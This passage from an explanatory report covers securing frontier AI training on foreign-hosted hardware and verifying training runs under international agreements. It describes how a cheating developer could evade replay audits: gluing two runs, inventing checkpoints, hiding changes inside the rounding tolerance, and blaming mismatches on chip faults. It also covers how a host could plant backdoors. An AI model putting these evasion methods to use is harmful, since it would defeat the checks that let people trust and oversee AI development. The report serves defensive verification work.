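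The disagreement was about who counts as an "insider". Anthropic had changed the policy in May 2025 to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. One Anthropic employee replied that this exclusion covered the critic's scenario. The critic objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and that the wider reading could add thousands of people. The employee explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that few people at partner companies had it. He believed Anthropic was well protected against partner staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation.

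Anthropic's deputy security chief said that the company applied the same protections in all its cloud environments and made no exceptions for partners. Another reply said that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its employees can read customers' data, and cited an outside review that found no gaps in the design. The critic answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating hardware protections. TEE.fail, published weeks earlier, supports that answer, although it doesn't show that anyone could defeat Anthropic's particular controls.

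Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is harder to apply abroad. The company argued that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they didn't significantly affect the risk. But a host state can choose the technicians, order them to cooperate and protect them from prosecution. American cloud companies would also risk criminal charges and their customers' trust if they stole a model, while a foreign intelligence service may care little about either.

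### The developer's own staff

A developer can make physical attacks harder by sending its own people to inspect hardware before installation, seal the racks, watch every repair and open randomly chosen nodes to look for added parts.

Suppose the developer wants two people at each of ten posts around the clock. Each of these 20 positions needs about five employees to cover all shifts, so this takes 100 people. At $300,000 a year each, they would cost about $8 million over 100 days, far less than the cost of the slowdown from confidential computing.

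Guards and confidential computing work best together. Encryption means that a host that wants to attack the training run has to tamper with the hardware, which the guards may notice. But the developer's staff depend on the host for visas, and the host's police can remove them from the building. If that happens, the developer no longer controls the machines and can't erase them, so it should assume that the host has the weights.

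### Replay in a trusted country

Replay works abroad if the audit machines are somewhere the host can't reach and the host doesn't know in advance what they will check. One design would run as follows:

1. After each step, the foreign cluster sends home a hash of the full training state, meaning the weights and the optimizer's records.
2. The developer then picks a step at random and asks for the state from just before it. The host can't alter that state without changing the hash it has already sent.
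3. Machines at home repeat the whole step with the developer's own copies of the code and data. They hash the new state and compare it with the host's hash for that step.

The audit catches swapped batches as well as false gradients because it uses the developer's own copy of the data. Checking the whole state also matters, because a host could otherwise compute every gradient correctly and then edit the weights.

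The home machines would form one extra replica of 128 nodes. Like the 65th replica described earlier, they would cost $7.3 million, and the network link would add to that. They could repeat all 64 replicas' work for one step in 46 minutes, but sending the 14 TB training state over a 10-gigabit link would take about 3.1 hours. This transfer time would limit the developer to checking about 770 of the 200,000 steps. If the host interfered with 1,200 steps, or just over 14 hours of training, the developer would have about a 99 percent chance of catching it.

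A single edit would have a 0.4 percent chance of falling on a checked step. The developer can catch more edits by also comparing each copy of the weights with the previous one. Adam moves each weight by only a small, roughly predictable amount per step, so a sudden large change would stand out. A small edit could still go unnoticed, though later training might weaken it.

The copies also serve as backups. Each copy is about three hours old when it finishes arriving, so if a missile hit the site or the host seized it, the developer would lose between three and six hours of training along with the machines. If the copies stop arriving, the developer should treat everything after the last successful check as untrusted.

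### Deciding what to send abroad

Theft of the weights is usually the main concern when deciding whether to train on machines hosted in another country. An egress limit does little when the host owns the network equipment that enforces it, and a host that reads the weights from a machine's memory may not need the network at all. Copying the weights also leaves the model unchanged, so replay can't reveal it, whereas a host that corrupts the training risks leaving the developer with evidence.

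The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to advanced chips, and it could lose that access if it were caught misbehaving. That risk deters the host less if it expects to copy the weights without anyone noticing.

Integrity decides what the developer can do with the finished model. A developer might accept that the host has a copy and still need to know that the model contains no backdoor before a government or a bank relies on it. These questions can settle where to train:

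1. **Would it be unacceptable for the host to have the weights?** If so, train at home. Confidential computing and guards reduce the risk of theft, but current hardware can't rule it out against a host with physical control.
2. **If the developer could accept that loss, will anyone use the model for sensitive work?** If so, train abroad only with replay at home, and build the replay system before the run starts. If replay isn't possible, keep the model away from sensitive work.
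3. **If neither applies, is the work separate from the developer's more sensitive models?** If so, it can go abroad with ordinary security. If its results will feed into one of those models, treat it as part of that model's training.

| Work | If the host copies the weights | If the host changes the results | Where to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next leading model | The developer may lose its lead | The model could contain a backdoor | At home |
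| Training a model for public release | Little loss, since anyone will be able to download it | Every user could receive the backdoor | Abroad, with replay |
| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | The host gets the current model | False answers enter the training data | At home, if the model is sensitive |
| Serving an older model | A limited loss | Local users may get altered answers | Abroad, with confidential computing |
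| Small experiments on public models | No loss | Researchers may draw wrong conclusions | Abroad, with important results repeated at home |

Serving the newest model abroad needs the same caution as training it there, because every serving site holds a complete copy of the weights. Confidential computing is worth using for both, and it costs much less for serving. Training the best model at home to protect its weights only delays the risk of theft if the developer then sends the finished model to a host it doesn't trust.

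## Proving a training run to another state under an agreement

Under an international agreement, the developer is the party that might cheat, whereas in the earlier cases it was protecting its training run from someone else. A state might declare a run that complies with the agreement and carry out a different one, or declare the actual run but omit some of its data. Other states therefore want evidence that every recorded weight update was computed from the previous weights using the declared data and code.

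Robust aggregation provides no such evidence. The developer controls all 64 replicas, and if they all train on forbidden data, the median of their gradients also comes from that data. Attestation is weak here too, because the suspect physically controls the chips that sign the statements.

Researchers call the inspected side the prover and the inspecting side the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) assumed a prover that wants to break the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. A verifier can deter such a prover without catching every violation, as long as the chance of detection is high enough.

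### How replay would work between states

In Shavit's scheme, firmware on each chip would pause it at random moments and record a hash of the weights in its memory. The developer would later have to produce a training record that leads to those weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for such a record. Put together, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

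1. Before training, the developer gives the verifier hashes of the dataset, the code and the settings. A public formula turns the dataset's hash into the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves regular checkpoints and hands over a hash of each one.
3. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. The developer brings the data, code and checkpoints for those segments to a facility that both sides trust, where machines confirm that they match the hashes.
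5. The facility recomputes each segment and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones.
6. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

The fixed seed prevents a developer from choosing "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model, or from arranging the data so that ordinary training steps lead to weights it had computed in advance. With the seed fixed, changing a single character of the dataset changes the starting weights and the order of all the data.

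A foreign verifier can't trust the developer's code the way a developer using replay to catch intruders can. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of "training" code that ignores the gradients and copies in finished weights hidden in the dataset. Replay would reproduce the result perfectly. The paper suggests accepting only code with the standard structure of training, in which a short, simple formula computes each change to the weights from the gradients. The facility could also recompute the gradients with its own software.

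### The odds of catching a false record

Suppose the example run saves 1,000 checkpoints, one every 200 steps (2.4 hours). At about 14 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint takes up 14 TB, so the full set of 14 petabytes would fill 700 hard drives of 20 TB. Replaying 30 segments costs 3 percent as much as the full run, or $14 million. A trusted facility with about 2,000 accelerators could replay them in 100 days.

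If the developer falsified a share f of the segments, replaying 30 of them catches at least one false segment with a probability of about

1 − (1 − f)^30

The exact figures below are slightly higher in places, because the verifier never picks the same segment twice.

| Falsified segments, out of 1,000 | Chance of detection with 30 replayed ($14 million) | Chance of detection with 100 replayed ($47 million) |
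|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 79% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 3 | 9% | 27% |
| 1 | 3% | 10% |

The verifier would have to replay 960 of the 1,000 segments to have a 96 percent chance of finding a single false one, and that would take almost as much compute as the run itself.

A developer may need to falsify only one segment of a training record to hide how it trained a model. In a gluing attack, the developer trains one model openly and another in secret, then presents the early checkpoints of the first and the late checkpoints of the second as a single run. Every segment is genuine except the one that joins the two runs. The developer could have trained the secret model on anything before that point.

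Random replay is therefore a poor defence against gluing, so the verifier also needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One such test measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since a jump from one model to another is unusually long. A developer could disguise the jump by inventing checkpoints along a straight line between the two models.

Choi and colleagues developed a test for invented checkpoints. A language model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that supposedly produced it, the record is probably false. They tried the test on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, using 1 percent of the text in each segment. It exposed the invented checkpoints and also detected gluing, because the later model had not memorized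 the earlier text.

They estimate that these tests add 1.3 percent to the computing cost of training, or about $6 million in the example run, not counting replay. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, of up to a billion parameters, but seemed weaker near the end of training, when the weights change more slowly. A developer might prefer to add forbidden data at that stage.

The memory test can't detect data that the developer never declared, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Replay can detect such data. When Choi and colleagues added 5 percent undeclared computer code to one segment, the replayed weights clearly differed from the recorded ones. The segment's weights had also moved unusually far, so a verifier would know where to replay. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape detection, and that their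 method can't yet find an inserted backdoor.

Their method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't commit in advance to data that the model hasn't generated yet.

Developers have some reason to prepare before any agreement exists, because they can't create a trustworthy record of a training run afterwards. Fixing the seed and hashing the data and checkpoints add little overhead during training. Shavit suggests that companies start publishing hashed records of their large runs, which would at least show that the process is practical.

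### What could hide inside the tolerance

Because of rounding, replay on different machines rarely gives exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved:

error = |R − E| ÷ ½(|R − S| + |E − S|)

Here S is the recorded starting weights, E is the recorded ending weights, R is the replayed ending weights, and the bars mean distance. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below some limit. A low limit leads to false accusations, while a high one lets a cheating developer deviate further from the declared run without being caught.

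The small differences that a replay check tolerates can add up, because each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, including any change already hidden in it. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights move the same distance in every segment but in unrelated directions, and that the tolerance is 1 percent of that distance. After 1,000 segments, the weights end up about 32 times that distance from where they started. A developer that hid a 1 percent push in the same direction in every segment would have moved them 10 times that distance. Real training is less random than this, but a small tolerance doesn't guarantee a small effect on the finished model.

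The best remedy is to make training repeatable bit for bit, so that the verifier can demand an exact match. Zheng and colleagues did this at ByteDance with almost no slowdown. But Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured a slowdown of 1.6 percent when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on short sequences and 8.2 percent on sequences four times as long. Most of the slowdown came from the attention calculation, which relates each word to the others. The slowdown evidently depends on the model and the software.

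An exact match also requires matching hardware, which could be hard to obtain if the developer uses its own proprietary chips. If a rival state supplies the chips, the verifier may suspect that state of tampering with them.

A cheating developer can also blame any mismatch on a faulty chip. At the rates of silent data corruption that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, the example run would have about 1,600 to 16,000 such errors, far more than the 80 incidents implied by ByteDance's figures. They say that telling these faults apart from deliberate changes is an unsolved problem. A verifier could require the developer to find and correct faults during training, so that the final record has to match exactly.

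### Replacing the trusted facility with a mathematical proof

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call a computing facility that rival states both trust "a tall order". The developer has to believe that its weights, data and code won't leak, and the verifier has to believe that the machines' reports are accurate.

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for such a facility. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could prove that it had followed the declared procedure while keeping the weights secret. But proving every calculation in a training run has been impractical. Baker and colleagues put the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) adds that such proofs don't hide the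 training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a cheaper design that keeps the procedure private and checks random samples of the calculations:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, its starting weights and a full description of one training step.
2. During training, the accelerators hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices on the network cables separately hash the traffic between nodes.
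3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results.
4. The developer reruns that part of the step and feeds the numbers into a program that produces the proof.
5. The proof shows that the numbers match the earlier hashes and that the arithmetic is right, including the chips' own rounding. The auditor never sees the numbers.

If 1 percent of the entries in a set of results are wrong, checking 4,605 random entries has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing all of them. The network devices make it harder for the developer to invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

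Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project an overhead of about 2 to 10 percent for a 405-billion-parameter model, mostly from making training repeatable. The same percentages would add $9 million to $47 million to the cost of the example run. Proving one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs, so the auditor would usually check much smaller pieces. The researchers' sample plan for a 100,000-step run has 10,610 checks, at a total cost of about $326,000. If each check starts at a different random step, roughly nine in ten steps receive no check of their own, so a single falsified step could go undetected.

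One estimate is that a working version could be ready in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. That schedule depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the full gradient calculation for a language model in the number formats that chips use, which nobody has done. The first target is a model with a million parameters, a millionth of the size of the model in the example run. Nobody has built an open, trustworthy device that can hash network traffic at full speed, and engineers also need a reliable way to match that traffic to the numbers in the model.

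The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several sites, traffic inside a node, or mixture-of-experts models. Many leading models rely on at least one of these. The 36-month estimate therefore applies to simpler training than many states would want to check.

Some narrower proofs need much less work. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The work this proof requires doesn't grow with the length of training. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it wouldn't show what data the developer used.

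### Chips that nobody declared

A state could pass every replay test on its declared run and still train a forbidden model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared work from looking for undeclared work, which could run on known chips or hidden ones.

Random inspections work well for known chips if the chips keep accurate logs. Suppose a state owns a million registered chips and secretly uses 65,536 of them for a run like the example. Inspectors who examined 34 chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one used in the run. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021, could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for large runs. But many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

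Without such logs, inspectors could measure a cluster's power use and check whether the declared work accounts for it. This is imprecise, because chips can do from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their theoretical maximum work, depending on the job. If the developer of the example run hid 10 percent of its cluster's work, it would gain about 16 million accelerator-hours, more than the 10 million or so GPU-hours that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for their entire 405-billion-parameter run.

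Hidden chips are harder still, since inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know exists. Shavit proposes tracking every chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so tracking would start at only a few sites. People who work on a model might also report a violation. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

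### Inspection equipment that could spy or sabotage

A device that reads traffic between nodes can see gradients and perhaps weights, which a rival's intelligence service would like to copy. If the device can also change the traffic, an agreement meant to prove the run's integrity could give a rival a new way to compromise it by inserting false gradients.

Baker and colleagues suggest that all sides use the same simple, open design, examine it together and take apart a random sample of the devices. The developer would control what leaves the building, so a device could send out a verdict but not a model. A read-only device on the cable would be safer than one that traffic has to pass through. These precautions resemble the egress limits that developers already use against theft, but here both sides have to trust them.

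Some proposals would go further and make chips stop working unless the verifier regularly approved their use. This would enforce the agreement automatically, but it would also let the verifier shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger.

### Why chip counting should come first

A cheating state will choose the method least likely to expose it. If replay had a 96 percent chance of exposing a false record, but inspectors had only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state would build the hidden cluster. Spending more on replay wouldn't help until inspectors got better at finding hidden clusters.

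Chip counting is also closer to ready, as the estimates below show.

| Method | How soon it could work |
|---|---|
| Visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Immediately, if states allow access (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | With little preparation, though their reliability is uncertain (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
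| Zero-knowledge proofs of simpler training runs | About three years, if researchers solve the open problems (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) |
| Replay in a shared facility, combined with power sensors | No date; probably possible to evade until research advances (Baker and colleagues) |
| Verification features inside the chips | No date; might require replacing millions of chips (Baker and colleagues) |

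Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar order for an agreement on chips. States would first register each advanced chip under a unique identity, then track its owners and carry out random audits, and only later rely on features inside the chips. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread a run over many small sites.

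They see promise in limiting the network links between groups of chips, which would require no access to code. In the example run, a group of 128 accelerators sends about 11.5 GB a second just to average gradients, while serving a million tokens a second takes about 4 MB a second. A limit between those figures would allow the group to serve users but not to train in the usual way. Developers could partly get around the limit by compressing their updates and exchanging them less often, as participants in the Covenant run did.

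### Which rules depend on integrity

A state that only wants to limit the size of training runs can do much of the verification by counting and monitoring chips. Gradient integrity is essential when a rule depends on how the developer trained the model.

| Rule | Main evidence needed | Does it depend on training integrity? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a certain size | Chip counts, site monitoring and network limits | Mostly no |
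| Report every large run | Chip counts and an account of what the chips did | Partly, since a false record could hide a second run |
| Test every model before release | Proof that the tested weights are the released ones | No, if the tests can reveal the danger |
| No large-scale training on weapons data | A true record of the data | Yes |
| A limit on reinforcement learning | A true record of the training method | Yes |
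| No backdoors in a model that several states will use | An exact record of the data, code and updates, plus checks of the data | Yes, with little or no tolerance |

The limit on reinforcement learning would be especially hard to verify, because neither the tests from 2023 nor the 2026 proof design covers that kind of training. A total ban on some type of data would also be hard to verify. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule that covers 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily one that covers all of it. Negotiators could instead limit large amounts of dangerous data and test the finished model for the effects of small amounts.
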